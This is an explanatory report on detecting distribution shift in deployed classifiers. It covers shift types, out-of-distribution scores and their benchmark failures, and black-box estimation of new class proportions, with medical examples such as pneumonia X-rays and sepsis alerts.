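# Detecting and Explaining Distribution Shift in Deployed Classifiers: Out-of-Distribution Scores, Black-Box Shift Detection and Concept-Based Explanations

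## What can change after deployment, and what a monitor can see

A classifier is a program that assigns each input, such as an X-ray or a patient's record, to one of a fixed set of classes. Its developers fit it to examples whose correct classes they know, then measure its accuracy on further examples of the same kind. That accuracy carries over to new inputs only if they follow the same distribution, meaning that the same kinds of case appear in the same proportions. Often they don't, for example because a hospital buys new scanners or because flu cases rise and fall with the seasons. The mismatch between the development data and the data seen in use is called distribution shift (or dataset shift). People who run classifiers want to notice such shifts and know whether they matter, usually before anyone has checked which recent answers were right.

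*Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors* (Lipton, Wang and Smola, 2018) gives the example of a hospital that trains a pneumonia classifier in August, on chest X-rays from a year in which 0.1% of patients had pneumonia. For several months the classifier flags about 0.1% of new patients, but in January it flags 5% of the past week's patients.

If the hospital took 1,000 X-rays that week, the classifier flagged fifty, when the old rate would have produced about one. That is too many to be chance. Nobody altered the classifier, and a fixed classifier gives the same answer to the same X-ray, so the X-rays must have changed. This does not show that 5% of the patients have pneumonia, or that the classifier has become less accurate. Lipton and colleagues suspect that the real rate is above 5%, because a classifier trained on data in which pneumonia was very rare will lean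 towards "healthy" when an image is ambiguous. But a new X-ray machine whose images the classifier misreads would also increase the number of flags, even if pneumonia were no more common.

Something similar to the January example happened in the spring of 2020. Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021), in *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, counted the alerts from the Epic Sepsis Model, a commercial program that warns of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Between three weeks before and three weeks after the first COVID-19 case, the share of patients who triggered an alert on a given day rose from 9% to 21%. Part of the increase came from hospitals cancelling elective surgery and holding 35% fewer patients. The earlier 953 daily alerts, spread over the remaining 6,634 patients, would have raised the share to 14%. But the number of alerts also rose, to 1,363 a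 day, and the University of Michigan paused them after nurses reported too many. Wong and colleagues did not measure whether the alerts had become less accurate. Alerts can also increase without an increase in disease. *Longitudinal Model Shifts of Machine Learning–Based Clinical Risk Prediction Models* describes a hospital where alerts for kidney injury, delirium and sepsis rose over the years, as did false alarms, while the incidence of all three conditions stayed about the same.

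### Four kinds of shift

Write x for an input and y for its correct class. The source distribution P, with densities p, is the one that supplied the training and reference data. The target distribution Q, with densities q, is the one the classifier meets in use. The probability of meeting a given input together with a given class splits into two factors in two ways:

p(x, y) = p(x) p(y|x) = p(y) p(x|y)

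Here p(x) is how often each input occurs, p(y|x) is the probability that input x belongs to class y, p(y) is the proportion of each class, and p(x|y) is the distribution of inputs within a class. Both factorizations are always valid. González, Moreo and Sebastiani (2023), in *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift*, note that the left-hand factorization is convenient when the input causes the label, and the right-hand one when the label causes the input, as a disease causes symptoms. The standard kinds of shift come from changing one factor while the other stays fixed.

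Under covariate shift, the inputs change but the relation of label to input does not, so q(x, y) = q(x) p(y|x). *A Causal Framework for Mitigating Data Shifts in Healthcare* (Butler, Riley and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model trained on younger patients and then used on older ones. Accuracy can fall even though no individual patient has become harder to diagnose. For example, a classifier that is right for 95% of patients under 65 and 80% of older patients has an accuracy of 92% when older patients make up 20% of the total, and 86% when they make up 60%.

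Label shift means that the class proportions change but the appearance of each class does not, so q(x, y) = q(y) p(x|y). A pneumonia outbreak is a natural example, if pneumonia looks the same on an X-ray in January as it did in August. If the share of patients with pneumonia rises from 0.1% to 5%, the odds of pneumonia before anyone looks at the image rise about 53-fold, and by Bayes' rule so do the odds after looking. A faint shadow that meant pneumonia one time in ten in August now means pneumonia about 85% of the time. A classifier from August still treats it as one in ten, so Lipton and colleagues expect it to undercount pneumonia cases.

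Concept drift is a change in the relation between input and label, so that q(y|x) differs from p(y|x). Butler and colleagues cite the redefinition of sepsis, when Sepsis-3 replaced Sepsis-2 and the criteria moved from markers of inflammation to markers of organ dysfunction. An infected patient with signs of inflammation but working organs counted as septic under the old criteria but not under the new ones, so the correct label for the same chart changed.

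Semantic shift introduces classes absent from training, so q(y) > 0 for some class with p(y) = 0. In *OpenMIBOOD*, Gutbrod, Rauber and colleagues (2025) trained a classifier to tell brain scans of cognitively normal people from scans of people with Alzheimer's disease, then gave its detectors scans showing strokes and large tumours. Neither label is correct for such a scan, and Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2021) argue in *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* that the model should make no prediction. A new class can also be recorded under an existing label. COVID-19 had no diagnosis code until April 2020, and hospitals recorded earlier cases as pneumonia or acute respiratory distress. In their records, pneumonia itself would have appeared to change.

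These types of shift can overlap. Label shift changes p(y|x), as the faint shadow example shows, so a loose reading of concept drift would include it. González and colleagues separate the two by requiring that p(x|y) also change in concept drift. They also point out that if two classes never overlap in appearance, a change in their proportions fits the definitions of both label shift and covariate shift. Gutbrod and colleagues classify a new scanner as covariate shift, while Butler and colleagues use new imaging equipment to illustrate another type, in which class proportions stay the same and p(x|y) changes. The same replacement can fit both descriptions if a given image still points to the same diagnosis, but nobody can tell from the images alone whether it does. Butler and colleagues add that mixtures of shifts are more common than pure ones in healthcare.

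Terminology varies too, so the safest way to tell which shift a paper means is to look for the formula. Label shift is also called prior probability shift or target shift. Yang and colleagues use "semantic (label) shift" for the arrival of new classes, while *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) uses "semantic shift" as a heading for both label shift and concept drift.

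In "concept drift", "concept" means whatever the label stands for, such as sepsis. In research on explaining classifiers, it means a property of the input that people can name, such as shape, size or background. If the tumours in a hospital's scans become much larger on average, a concept in the second sense has changed, but there may be no concept drift. In this report, "concept" has the second meaning except in the phrase "concept drift".

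### What the monitor has and lacks

Someone checking on the pneumonia classifier in January has labelled reference data from the source distribution, new X-rays without correct diagnoses, and the classifier itself, perhaps only as a black box. Subasri, Krishnan and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting and Remediating Harmful Data Shifts*, faced this problem with a model for seven Toronto hospitals that predicts whether a patient will die in hospital within two weeks. For patients who survive, the true label arrives two weeks after the prediction, and the researchers concluded that waiting for a visible drop in performance was impractical. In other settings, a label requires a specialist's time or never arrives. Dolin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health*, cite a review in which only 9% of the AI health tools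 registered with the US Food and Drug Administration had any plan for surveillance after deployment.

Without labels, a monitor cannot detect every shift that causes errors. If the criteria for sepsis change overnight but the patients do not, the inputs keep the same distribution and the fixed classifier gives the same answers, some of which are now wrong. No statistic that uses only inputs and answers can detect this change. Lipton and colleagues state more generally that detecting a shift, measuring it and correcting for it are impossible without assumptions about how the joint distribution of x and y changes.

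Monitoring a deployed classifier raises four separate questions, each with its own statistical tools: whether a particular input is unfamiliar, whether the stream of inputs has changed, what changed, and whether the change hurts performance. The jump from 0.1% to 5% shows that the stream has changed but leaves the other three questions open.

### The statistical terms

To judge a single input, a monitor computes an out-of-distribution (OOD) score, which is usually meant to be higher for inputs unlike the source data. Inputs beyond a threshold go to a human, and the others pass. Researchers commonly evaluate these scores with two measures, AUROC and FPR95. AUROC is the probability that the score ranks a random in-distribution input as more familiar than a random OOD input, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. FPR95 is the share of OOD inputs that wrongly pass when the threshold is set so that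 95% of in-distribution inputs pass. *Out-of-Distribution Detection on Graphs (2025)* warns that some studies instead set the threshold to catch 95% of OOD inputs and report the share of in-distribution inputs rejected, so figures from different papers may not be comparable.

Neither measure accounts for how rare unfamiliar inputs are. If a clinic processes 1,000 scans a day, ten of them showing a condition absent from training, a score with an FPR95 of 40% would leave four of those ten undetected. The other six would go to a radiologist, along with about 50 ordinary scans, the 5% that are wrongly flagged.

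To check whether the input stream has changed, a monitor collects a batch of recent inputs, called a window, and compares it with reference data using a two-sample test. The test measures the difference between the two batches as a single number and gives a p-value, the probability of a difference at least that large if both batches came from the same distribution. Subasri and colleagues used a 14-day window and counted a p-value below 0.05 as a shift. With that cut-off, about one window in twenty raises an alarm when nothing has changed, so a weekly test yields two or three false alarms a year.

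A p-value is not the probability that no shift has occurred, and it does not measure the size of a shift. The American Statistical Association makes both points in *The ASA's Statement on p-Values* (Wasserstein and Lazar, 2016), and adds that any effect, however tiny, can give a small p-value if the sample is big enough. For example, if a classifier flags 5.0% of the X-rays in one batch and 5.1% in another, the p-value is about 0.9 with 1,000 X-rays in each batch and about 0.001 with a million in each.

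Working out what changed often starts from the confusion matrix, a table of the classifier's answers against the truth on labelled reference data. Here is an invented one for the pneumonia classifier, with 100,000 patients:

| | Has pneumonia | Does not have pneumonia |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 60 | 40 |
| Not flagged | 40 | 99,860 |

In August, the classifier flags 100 patients and 100 patients have pneumonia, so its overall rate of 0.1% is correct. It misses 40 patients with pneumonia and wrongly flags 40 without it, and these errors cancel out only at August's class proportions. Under label shift, it still flags 60% of patients with pneumonia and 0.04% of the others, so black-box shift estimation can use these rates to estimate the true rate of pneumonia from January's flags.

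Dolin and colleagues call a shift harmful if performance M, for instance accuracy, has dropped from its pre-deployment level by more than τ, the largest drop the users will tolerate. They rightly treat harm as a separate hypothesis from whether the data have changed, since a shift can also improve performance. If the age example is reversed, so that the population shifts from older to younger, a two-sample test finds a shift of the same size, but accuracy rises from 86% to 92%.

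## Out-of-distribution scores: how they judge a single input, and where they fail

A classifier that distinguishes pneumonia from healthy lungs labels any image as one or the other, even a photograph of a cat. An out-of-distribution (OOD) score, computed for each input as it arrives, is meant to flag such images.

### From an image to a decision

Most of the classifiers in this research are neural networks. The network first turns an input image x into a few hundred to a few thousand numbers, called features, that summarize it. A final layer then combines the features into one number per class, called a logit, and the class with the largest logit is the answer. An OOD score is a formula that turns the features or the logits, which the network computes anyway, into a single number. Most of these scores can be added to a finished classifier without retraining it, so papers call them post hoc.

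Developers set the threshold using only familiar data. They compute the score for, say, 1,000 reference X-rays that the network did not train on, sort the results, and put the threshold just above the 950th lowest. This fixes the false-alarm rate at about 5% for as long as the distribution of familiar X-rays stays the same. It does not control how many unfamiliar images go undetected, because that depends on what those images look like, which nobody knows when setting the threshold.

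### Confidence, energy and distance

The simplest score uses the classifier's confidence. The softmax function converts the logits f_1(x), …, f_K(x) of K classes into positive numbers that add up to 1:

p̂(c|x) = exp(f_c(x)) / Σ_k exp(f_k(x))

The maximum softmax probability is the largest of the class probabilities a classifier outputs, and 1 minus that maximum serves as the OOD score. *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (2016) proposed it on the expectation that networks are less confident about inputs unlike their training data. The paper also warns that networks often assign high probabilities to inputs they misclassify, so a confidence of 0.9 need not mean a 90% chance of being right. The score can still work if familiar inputs get higher maximum probabilities than unfamiliar ones most of the time.

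The energy score uses the same logits differently:

E(x) = −T log Σ_k exp(f_k(x)/T)

T is a constant called the temperature. With T = 1, as *Leveraging Intermediate Representations for Better Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) points out, the sum is just the denominator of the softmax formula. The energy is then close to minus the largest logit, so it is low when at least one class gets strong support and high when none does. High energy counts as unfamiliar. (Many papers flip the signs of these scores, so that high means familiar.)

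Softmax confidence depends only on the differences between logits. Adding 10 to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged and lowers the energy by 10. The two scores can therefore disagree, as in this invented example of a classifier for cats, dogs and trucks:

| Image | Cat logit | Dog logit | Truck logit | Softmax confidence | Energy (T = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A cat that looks like a dog | 12 | 11 | 2 | 0.73 | −12.3 |
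| A garden shed | 0 | −1 | 4 | 0.98 | −4.0 |

For the cat, the confidence is about 1/(1 + e⁻¹) = 0.73, and the energy is about −log(e¹² + e¹¹) = −12.3. Suppose that 95% of familiar images have a confidence of at least 0.80, and that 95% have an energy of at most −6. A confidence threshold of 0.80 then rejects the cat and accepts the shed, while an energy threshold of −6 accepts the cat and rejects the shed. The cat's two animal logits are close together, but both are large, as they would be for a typical pet. The shed looks only slightly like a truck and even less like an animal, and softmax turns that small lead into a confidence of 0.98. Energy would also fail to reject a shed with logits of 10, 9 and 14, which would have the same confidence and an energy of −14.0.

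*Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection* (2020) shows that, at T = 1, the logarithm of the softmax confidence equals the energy plus the largest logit. Unfamiliar inputs tend to have a higher energy and a smaller largest logit, so these changes partly cancel and the confidence changes little. In one of the paper's examples, a familiar image and a photograph of a house number had confidences of 1.0 and 0.99, but energies of −11.19 and −7.11.

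Distance scores look at the features instead. Write h(x) for the feature vector of x, m_c for the average feature vector of the training images in class c, and S for the covariance matrix of the features around their class averages, pooled over all classes. The Mahalanobis score is the distance to the nearest class average:

d(x) = min over c of (h(x) − m_c)ᵀ S⁻¹ (h(x) − m_c)

The matrix S⁻¹ rescales each direction by how much familiar images vary along it. Suppose one feature has a standard deviation of 10 within classes and another, uncorrelated with it, has a standard deviation of 1. A difference of 5 units from the average then adds 0.25 to the score along the first feature and 25 along the second. The formula models each class as a normal distribution with the same covariance.

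Nearest-neighbour scores drop that assumption and measure how far h(x) lies from the closest training features, which requires storing the training features. Activation shaping alters the features before computing the energy. One such method, ReAct, caps unusually large values, which unfamiliar images often produce. Another, ASH, sets small values to zero and rescales the rest.

### Results on near and far images

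To compare scores, researchers mix a classifier's ordinary test images with images from other datasets. *OpenOOD* (2022), a widely used benchmark, sorts those other datasets into near-OOD sets, which contain new classes in much the same style as the training images, and far-OOD sets, whose new classes also look obviously different. For a classifier trained on animals and vehicles, a set of handwritten digits is far-OOD.

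*OpenOOD v1.5* (2023) applies this near/far scheme to ImageNet-1K, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, and notes that with so many classes it is hard to separate near from far by meaning. Its near group contains SSB-hard, which has 49,000 images from 980 other categories of the wider ImageNet collection, and NINCO, which has 5,879 images checked by hand for objects from ImageNet-1K classes. The far group contains photographs of plant and animal species (iNaturalist), close-ups of textures, and a varied set called OpenImage-O. Detectors do much better on the far group, which gives the division some support after the fact.

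Two 2026 papers report results on this benchmark for ResNet-50, a common image network: *An Information-Theoretic Framework for Feature Construction in Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Mondal, Xie and colleagues) and *Bounding Box Anomaly Scoring for simple and efficient Out-of-Distribution detection* (Yahiaoui, Daniel and colleagues). SCALE, in the last row, is an activation-shaping method that builds on ASH.

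| Score | AUROC, near | AUROC, far | FPR95, near | FPR95, far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax confidence | 0.76 | 0.85 | 66% | 51% |
| Energy | 0.76 | 0.89 | – | – |
| Mahalanobis | 0.55 | 0.74 | 85% | 63% |
| Nearest neighbours | 0.71 | 0.90 | 71% | 34% |
| ASH | 0.78 | 0.96 | 63% | 19% |
| SCALE | 0.81 | 0.97 | 60% | 17% |

Ten years of work on these scores has improved detection mainly for far images. SCALE lets through a third as many far images as softmax confidence, the 2016 baseline, but it still lets through 60% of near images, against 66% for the baseline. The energy score improves on softmax confidence for far images and matches it for near ones, so its advantage in the house-number example does not carry over to new classes that resemble the old ones. The FPR95 figures come from Yahiaoui and colleagues, whose main comparison leaves out the energy score.

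The ranking also depends heavily on the network. When Yahiaoui and colleagues repeated the comparison with a vision transformer, a different type of image network, ASH's AUROC on far images fell to 0.52, about chance. Mahalanobis distance, which performed worst in the table, rose to 0.93 on far images and 0.79 on near ones.

Networks of the same type can give opposite results when they are trained differently. Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger (2026), in *Unified Multi-Layer Subspace Modeling for Cross-Domain OOD Detection*, tested ImageNet with different ResNet-50 weights and added two "extreme" sets, one of digits and one of clothing. Their average AUROC was 0.42 for energy and 0.90 for Mahalanobis distance. The extra sets cannot account for the reversal. Even if energy had scored zero on both, its average over the near and far groups would be at most about 0.63, compared with 0.83 in the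 table. By the same reasoning, the Mahalanobis average over those two groups must be at least 0.85, compared with 0.65 in the table.

A developer who picked a score from the ImageNet table would have chosen badly for two medical imaging tasks, endoscopy video and brain scans. On endoscopy video, part of the medical benchmark that Gutbrod and colleagues built, Krumpl and colleagues measured an AUROC of 0.40 for softmax confidence and 0.33 for energy. Both are below chance, meaning that unfamiliar images usually scored as more familiar than the endoscopy images. Mahalanobis distance reached 0.74 on endoscopy video and 0.99 on brain scans.

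### Familiar classes that look different

Near and far images both belong to new classes, so rejecting them is clearly right. It is less clear whether to reject an image of a familiar class in an unfamiliar form, such as a cartoon of a dog, and benchmarks differ on this.

The full-spectrum version of *OpenOOD v1.5* counts such images as in-distribution. The detector should accept ordinary test photographs, images with added noise, blur or weather effects (ImageNet-C), sketches, paintings and cartoons of ImageNet classes (ImageNet-R), and a new set of ordinary photographs of the same classes (ImageNet-V2). *Mitigating Simplicity Bias in OOD Detection through Object Co-occurrence Analysis* (Dai, Chen and Yu, 2026) compares the same scores under the standard and full-spectrum rules. With a vision transformer, the average AUROC of the energy score fell from 0.82 to 0.68, and its AUROC on SSB-hard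 fell from 0.67 to 0.52. With DINOv2, a network trained on a large set of unlabelled images, the energy score's AUROC on SSB-hard dropped to 0.48. At that level, an ordinary photograph of a new class is about as likely to pass as an altered image of a known class. The paper's own method, which checks whether the objects in an image also appeared together in training, had the best average with DINOv2, but that average also fell, from 0.88 to 0.77.

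Mondal and colleagues, by contrast, count covariate-shifted images as OOD because such images can make the network's answers unreliable. With ResNet-50, the energy score separated ordinary photographs from ImageNet-R with an AUROC of 0.87 and from ImageNet-C with 0.83. On ImageNet-V2, none of the 21 methods they compared exceeded 0.59. On images generated by BigGAN, nearest-neighbour distance had an AUROC of 0.38, so the synthetic images usually lay closer to the training data than real photographs did.

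Whether to reject these images depends on whether the classifier still labels them correctly. Dai and colleagues' classifier, tested on 200 ImageNet classes, was right on 94% of ordinary photographs, 86% of ImageNet-V2, 76% of ImageNet-C and 45% of ImageNet-R. Sending the sketches and cartoons in ImageNet-R to a human makes sense, since the classifier gets most of them wrong. Rejecting the noisy images in ImageNet-C would throw away about three correct answers for every wrong one. The V2 result is the most worrying for anyone who relies on these scores as a warning, because the error rate more than doubled, from 6% to 14%, on a kind of shift that every score Mondal and colleagues tried barely detected. The two papers used different classifiers, so this comparison is rough. Pooling the scores of a whole window of inputs may still reveal such a shift, but a single number cannot show what kind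 of shift it is.

### Unsure of the label, or outside the distribution?

*Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) argues that these failures do not call for better formulas. A classifier learns to tell its own classes apart. Its logits reflect how clearly an input belongs to one of those classes rather than another, and its features represent the input by properties that helped with that choice. Neither measures whether the input came from the source distribution, and training gives the network no reason to learn this.

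Scores computed from the logits reflect uncertainty over the label, which can be high even for a familiar input. For example, many ImageNet photographs show several objects but have only one official label. Li and colleagues used human annotations to find these photographs, and the networks were much less certain about them than about the rest. The logit scores separated them from ImageNet-OOD, a set of images from outside the 1,000 ImageNet classes, with an AUROC of only about 0.6. Li and colleagues treat the multi-object photographs as clearly in-distribution because they come from the same collection as the training data, but Mondal and colleagues count a set of multi-label images as a shift that detectors should flag. This disagreement supports Li and colleagues' remark that users ultimately decide what counts as OOD.

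Label uncertainty can also be low for an input from a class the network has never seen. Li and colleagues trained a small network to tell cars from trucks and then showed it dogs. It classified the dogs as trucks with nearly the same spread of confidence as for real trucks, so no threshold on confidence could separate the two. Larger networks made similar mistakes. A ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet was often highly confident about images of striped textures, and the logit scores were no better than chance at detecting them.

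Li and colleagues tested 14 networks on ImageNet-OOD, textures and iNaturalist. The average FPR95 was 66.5% for softmax confidence and above 60% for the energy score, the largest logit and the entropy of the probabilities, so most unfamiliar images passed as familiar.

They found even higher rates for a language model that judges whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. At least 95% of inputs from a dataset of image captions passed, but that dataset poses the same three-way question, so the model may have been right to answer. The other dataset, built from questions about Wikipedia articles, is a better test, and 83% to 88% of its inputs passed.

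Distance in feature space can also fail when the classifier hasn't learned features that separate a new class from the familiar ones. Li and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 to classify airplanes, cats and trucks, which it did with 95% accuracy, and then tested it on dogs. The dogs' features almost completely overlapped the cats', and Mahalanobis distance separated dogs from the three familiar classes with an AUROC of 0.537, barely better than chance. Fur and four legs are enough to tell a cat from an airplane or a truck, so the network did not learn what separates cats from dogs.

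Three classes are an extreme case, since a network that must separate 1,000 classes has to learn much finer distinctions. To measure the problem at that scale, Li and colleagues trained a linear classifier, which they call an oracle, on the labeled features of both familiar and OOD images, then tested it on further images. No real monitor has those labels, because nobody can label future unfamiliar inputs in advance. The oracle still could not cleanly separate the harder datasets, and Li and colleagues call the gap between its AUROC and 1 the irreducible error. The term is a little strong, because a linear oracle only approximates the best possible detector, and a nonlinear score such as Mahalanobis distance could in principle do better.

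Part of the shortfall comes from useful features being obscured by other features. When Li and colleagues used the OOD images to choose the most useful directions in feature space, and computed Mahalanobis distance in those directions only, its AUROC rose by more than 10 percentage points on average. The choice did not transfer to other datasets. For one vision transformer, the directions that worked best for ImageNet-OOD worsened detection of textures and iNaturalist species. A distance formula chosen without access to the unfamiliar data has to weight all directions in some general way, and will often weight them badly.

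### Proposed repairs

Li and colleagues go on to test the usual remedies. Outlier exposure adds unfamiliar images to the training itself, with the loss

L = E_in[CE(f(x), y)] + α E_out[CE(f(x′), u)]

The first term is the ordinary training loss on labelled images. CE is cross-entropy, the usual penalty for assigning low probability to the correct answer. In the second term, x′ is an image from a collection of outliers and u gives every class the same probability, so the term is smallest when the network spreads its confidence evenly over the classes. The constant α sets the weight of the second term.

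Li and colleagues tried this on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. Detection improved for most of the datasets of new classes, though not for handwritten digits, which look nothing like the outliers. But compared with ordinary training, the network's accuracy fell by more than 10% on images of familiar classes that came from other photo collections or had added corruption, and it also fell on standard test images. A hospital that expects to change scanners could lose more from this than it gains, because it wants the classifier to keep working on the new images.

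Another remedy is to train several networks, or to keep a probability distribution over one network's parameters, and to treat disagreement among the versions as a sign that an input is unfamiliar. Li and colleagues object that this disagreement measures the uncertainty about the parameters that remains after training. With unlimited data from the training distribution, the versions would stop disagreeing, but dogs would still be new to a classifier of airplanes, cats and trucks. When they fitted a linear last layer on a ResNet-18's features, the disagreement shrank and detection got worse as the training data grew.

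The objection is strongest for a linear layer like this one, because enough data can determine it completely. It is less clear for ensembles of whole networks, because two large networks can agree on every familiar image and still differ on others. This experiment does not test such ensembles.

A classifier can be trained to recognize unfamiliar inputs by adding an "other" class, which works for inputs that resemble the examples in that class. Li and colleagues trained a network to recognize keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of "other". It correctly assigned bottles and cans to "other" but did poorly on hamsters and mice, which are more like porcupines than like cups. An extra class may be the best option available when the unfamiliar inputs are predictable, such as blank or upside-down X-rays, but a new disease is not predictable in that way.

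Larger networks with broader pretraining have produced the clearest gains. In Li and colleagues' tests, the largest-logit score missed 80% of ImageNet-OOD images with a ResNet-50 and 45% with the largest DINOv2 network, which was pretrained on internet-scale data. The oracle's irreducible error for that network was still above 5%, but the gap between the oracle and the best real score was much larger. Knowing in advance which features to use would have closed much of that gap.

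Some of the gains from pretraining are also smaller than they appear. Li and colleagues found a sudden jump in detection among networks pretrained on ImageNet-21K, the larger collection from which ImageNet-OOD is drawn, but those networks had already been trained on the supposedly unfamiliar classes. This broader training is useful in practice, but it means the benchmark overstates how well the networks would handle inputs that are truly new.

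The features in these tests come from the network's last layers, which retain little of the detail that is irrelevant to the classes. Earlier layers retain more of it. Krumpl and colleagues combine features from early and late layers before measuring distance. On the endoscopy images, their method reached an AUROC of 0.93, compared with 0.74 for Mahalanobis distance on late features alone. On ImageNet, both methods reached 0.90. The network therefore still contains some of the information that Li and colleagues count as lost, at least for medical images.

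The most principled-looking remedy drops the classifier altogether. A generative model learns the density p(x) of the source data, and any input with a low density counts as unfamiliar. But the chance that an input is unfamiliar also depends on how often unfamiliar sources produce inputs like it. Let r(x) be the density of unfamiliar inputs and π their share of the total. By Bayes' rule,

odds that x is unfamiliar = (π / (1 − π)) × r(x) / p(x)

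The best score for telling unfamiliar inputs from familiar ones is the ratio of their densities, and a perfect model of p(x), the density of familiar inputs, supplies only the denominator. Li and colleagues illustrate this with familiar inputs drawn from a normal distribution centred on 0 and unfamiliar ones from a normal distribution centred on 2, both with a standard deviation of 1. A perfect density model flags inputs far from 0 on either side, and its AUROC is 0.86. A terrible model, centred far to the left, ranks inputs from left to right and reaches 0.92, the best possible. The perfect model does worse because it gives −2 and +2 the same score, although almost every input at −2 is familiar.

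The same thing happened with real data. Li and colleagues fitted a density model to ImageNet features, and each time they deliberately made the fit worse, detection of ImageNet-OOD improved. A Diffusion Transformer, a modern image generator, detected iNaturalist images reasonably well but failed badly on textures.

Density also depends on how finely the model distinguishes categories. Suppose half the training images are dogs of 1,000 breeds and half are cats of 10 breeds. A model that distinguishes breeds rates any given dog as 100 times less likely than any given cat, although both are in-distribution.

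All these remedies lack r(x), so every score relies on a guess about what unfamiliar inputs look like and works when that guess is right. Mondal and colleagues reach a similar conclusion by deriving activation-shaping rules mathematically from assumed distributions of unfamiliar features. They find that different assumptions lead to different rules. Setting small features to zero, as ASH does, suits unfamiliar data with many extreme values, while capping large features suits noisy unfamiliar data.

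Learning theory formalizes the same limit. Fang, Li and Liu (2024), in *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, prove that in several general settings no algorithm can learn to detect OOD inputs reliably from familiar data, though they add that some of the theorems' conditions may not hold in practice. Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, show that, roughly, detection becomes learnable in several of the impossible settings if the amount of training data needed may vary from case to case, instead of one amount having to suffice for all.

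### What the scores still do well

The scores can still be useful, even though Li and colleagues show that they come with no guarantee. The far-OOD results in the table are good, and the scores take little compute. In the earlier example of a clinic with ten unfamiliar scans a day, if all ten were far-OOD and the clinic's network behaved like the benchmark's, SCALE would catch about eight instead of six for the same number of false alarms.

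Softmax confidence adds almost nothing to the running time. Mondal and colleagues report that their shaping step takes microseconds per image on a data-centre GPU, and Krumpl and colleagues found that their multi-layer method added less than 1% to the running time with batches of 16 or more images. None of these scores requires labels for the new inputs or changes to the classifier.

The main practical risk is choosing a score by its published rank, because ranks often reverse between networks and between kinds of image. A developer can guard against this by testing several scores on the actual classifier, using examples of the unsuitable inputs it seems likely to receive. For a chest X-ray classifier, these might be X-rays of other body parts, badly exposed films, and scans of a disease left out of training. A score that rejects the other body parts but accepts the unseen disease is still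 useful, as long as nobody assumes the classifier is right about every X-ray the score accepts.

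## Estimating new class proportions from a classifier's predictions

When a disease becomes more common, each new patient may still look familiar, so a score computed for one input at a time can miss a change that shows up only in the totals. If a classifier's error rates are known and have stayed the same, we can use them to calculate the true share of positive cases from the share it now labels positive. Lipton and colleagues call the general form of this calculation black-box shift estimation (BBSE) because it uses only the classifier's predictions, not its internals.

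### From flag rate to prevalence

Take a detector that flags 90% of people with a disease (its recall) and 10% of people without it (its false-positive rate). In the source data 10% of people have the disease, so the detector flags

0.90 × 0.10 + 0.10 × 0.90 = 0.18

or 18% of everyone. This month it flags 34%. If people with the disease still look as they did, and so do people without it, the two rates have not changed, and the new prevalence q must satisfy

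0.34 = 0.90 q + 0.10 (1 − q)

which gives q = (0.34 − 0.10) / (0.90 − 0.10) = 0.30. The disease has become three times as common, although the number of flags has not even doubled. False alarms hide part of the rise, since they made up half of all flags at 10% prevalence and make up only a fifth at 30%.

The same formula works for the invented pneumonia classifier described earlier, which flags 60% of patients with pneumonia and 0.04% of the others. If it flags 5% of patients in January, the estimated pneumonia rate is about 8.3%, consistent with Lipton and colleagues' suspicion that the real rate was above 5%.

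Epidemiologists had the idea long before machine learning researchers did. Lipton and colleagues learned after submitting their paper that Buck, Gart and others had published an antecedent in 1966, in work on comparing a screening test with a reference test. In 2005 George Forman gave the name "quantification" to the task of estimating class proportions in a batch rather than labelling each item. González and colleagues list market research, ecology and epidemiology among its uses. Quantification researchers call the raw 34% "classify and count" and the corrected 30% "adjusted classify and count". Lipton and colleagues added error guarantees, a statistical test for shift, and experiments with image classifiers.

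Their derivation covers any number of classes. Write ŷ for the classifier's answer. The answer depends only on the input x, and under label shift the inputs within a class have the same distribution as before, so

q(ŷ|y) = p(ŷ|y)

The frequency of answer i on new data is then a sum over the true classes j:

q(ŷ = i) = Σ_j p(ŷ = i | y = j) q(y = j) = Σ_j p(ŷ = i, y = j) w_j

where w_j = q(y = j) / p(y = j) is the class weight, the factor by which class j has become more or less common. The numbers p(ŷ = i, y = j) form the confusion matrix C, as shares of all cases. Writing μ for the list of answer frequencies on new data, the equations become μ = C w, and the estimate is w = C⁻¹ μ. For the detector, C is

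| | Has the disease | Does not have the disease |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| Not flagged | 0.01 | 0.81 |

The equations 0.09 w₁ + 0.09 w₀ = 0.34 and 0.01 w₁ + 0.81 w₀ = 0.66 give w₁ = 3 and w₀ ≈ 0.78. This calculation does not require the classifier to be accurate or its stated probabilities to be right, as long as someone has measured its bias on labelled data.

### What has to be true

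BBSE depends most heavily on the assumption of label shift. Lipton and colleagues think this assumption is reasonable in medical diagnosis and when developers have trained a classifier on an artificial mix of classes, such as equal numbers of each.

BBSE requires every class in the new data to occur in the source data, because it divides by p(y) and C has no column for a class missing from the source data. If patients with a new disease arrive, the classifier will flag some of them for pneumonia, and BBSE will count them as a rise in pneumonia.

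Finally, C must be invertible, meaning that two different sets of class weights never produce the same proportions of answers. Developers can check this before deployment. Lipton and colleagues suggest that it holds whenever the classifier gives answer i more often to members of class i than to members of any other class, which is true for two or three classes but can fail for four. Suppose a classifier gets each class right half the time, spreads its errors on classes 1 and 2 evenly over 3 and 4, and spreads its errors on 3 and 4 evenly over 1 and 2. A batch split equally between classes 1 and 2 and a batch split equally between classes 3 and 4 would both produce each of the four answers 25% of the time. The answers can't distinguish these batches, so it is safer to check the matrix itself.

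A more common cause of failure is a rare class. If the classifier never gives "pneumonia" as its top answer, C has a row of zeros. Lipton and colleagues suggest averaging the classifier's probabilities instead of counting its answers, since the probability of pneumonia may still be higher for patients who have it. Another option is to merge the classes that cause the problem, which loses their separate frequencies but still allows accurate estimates for the other classes.

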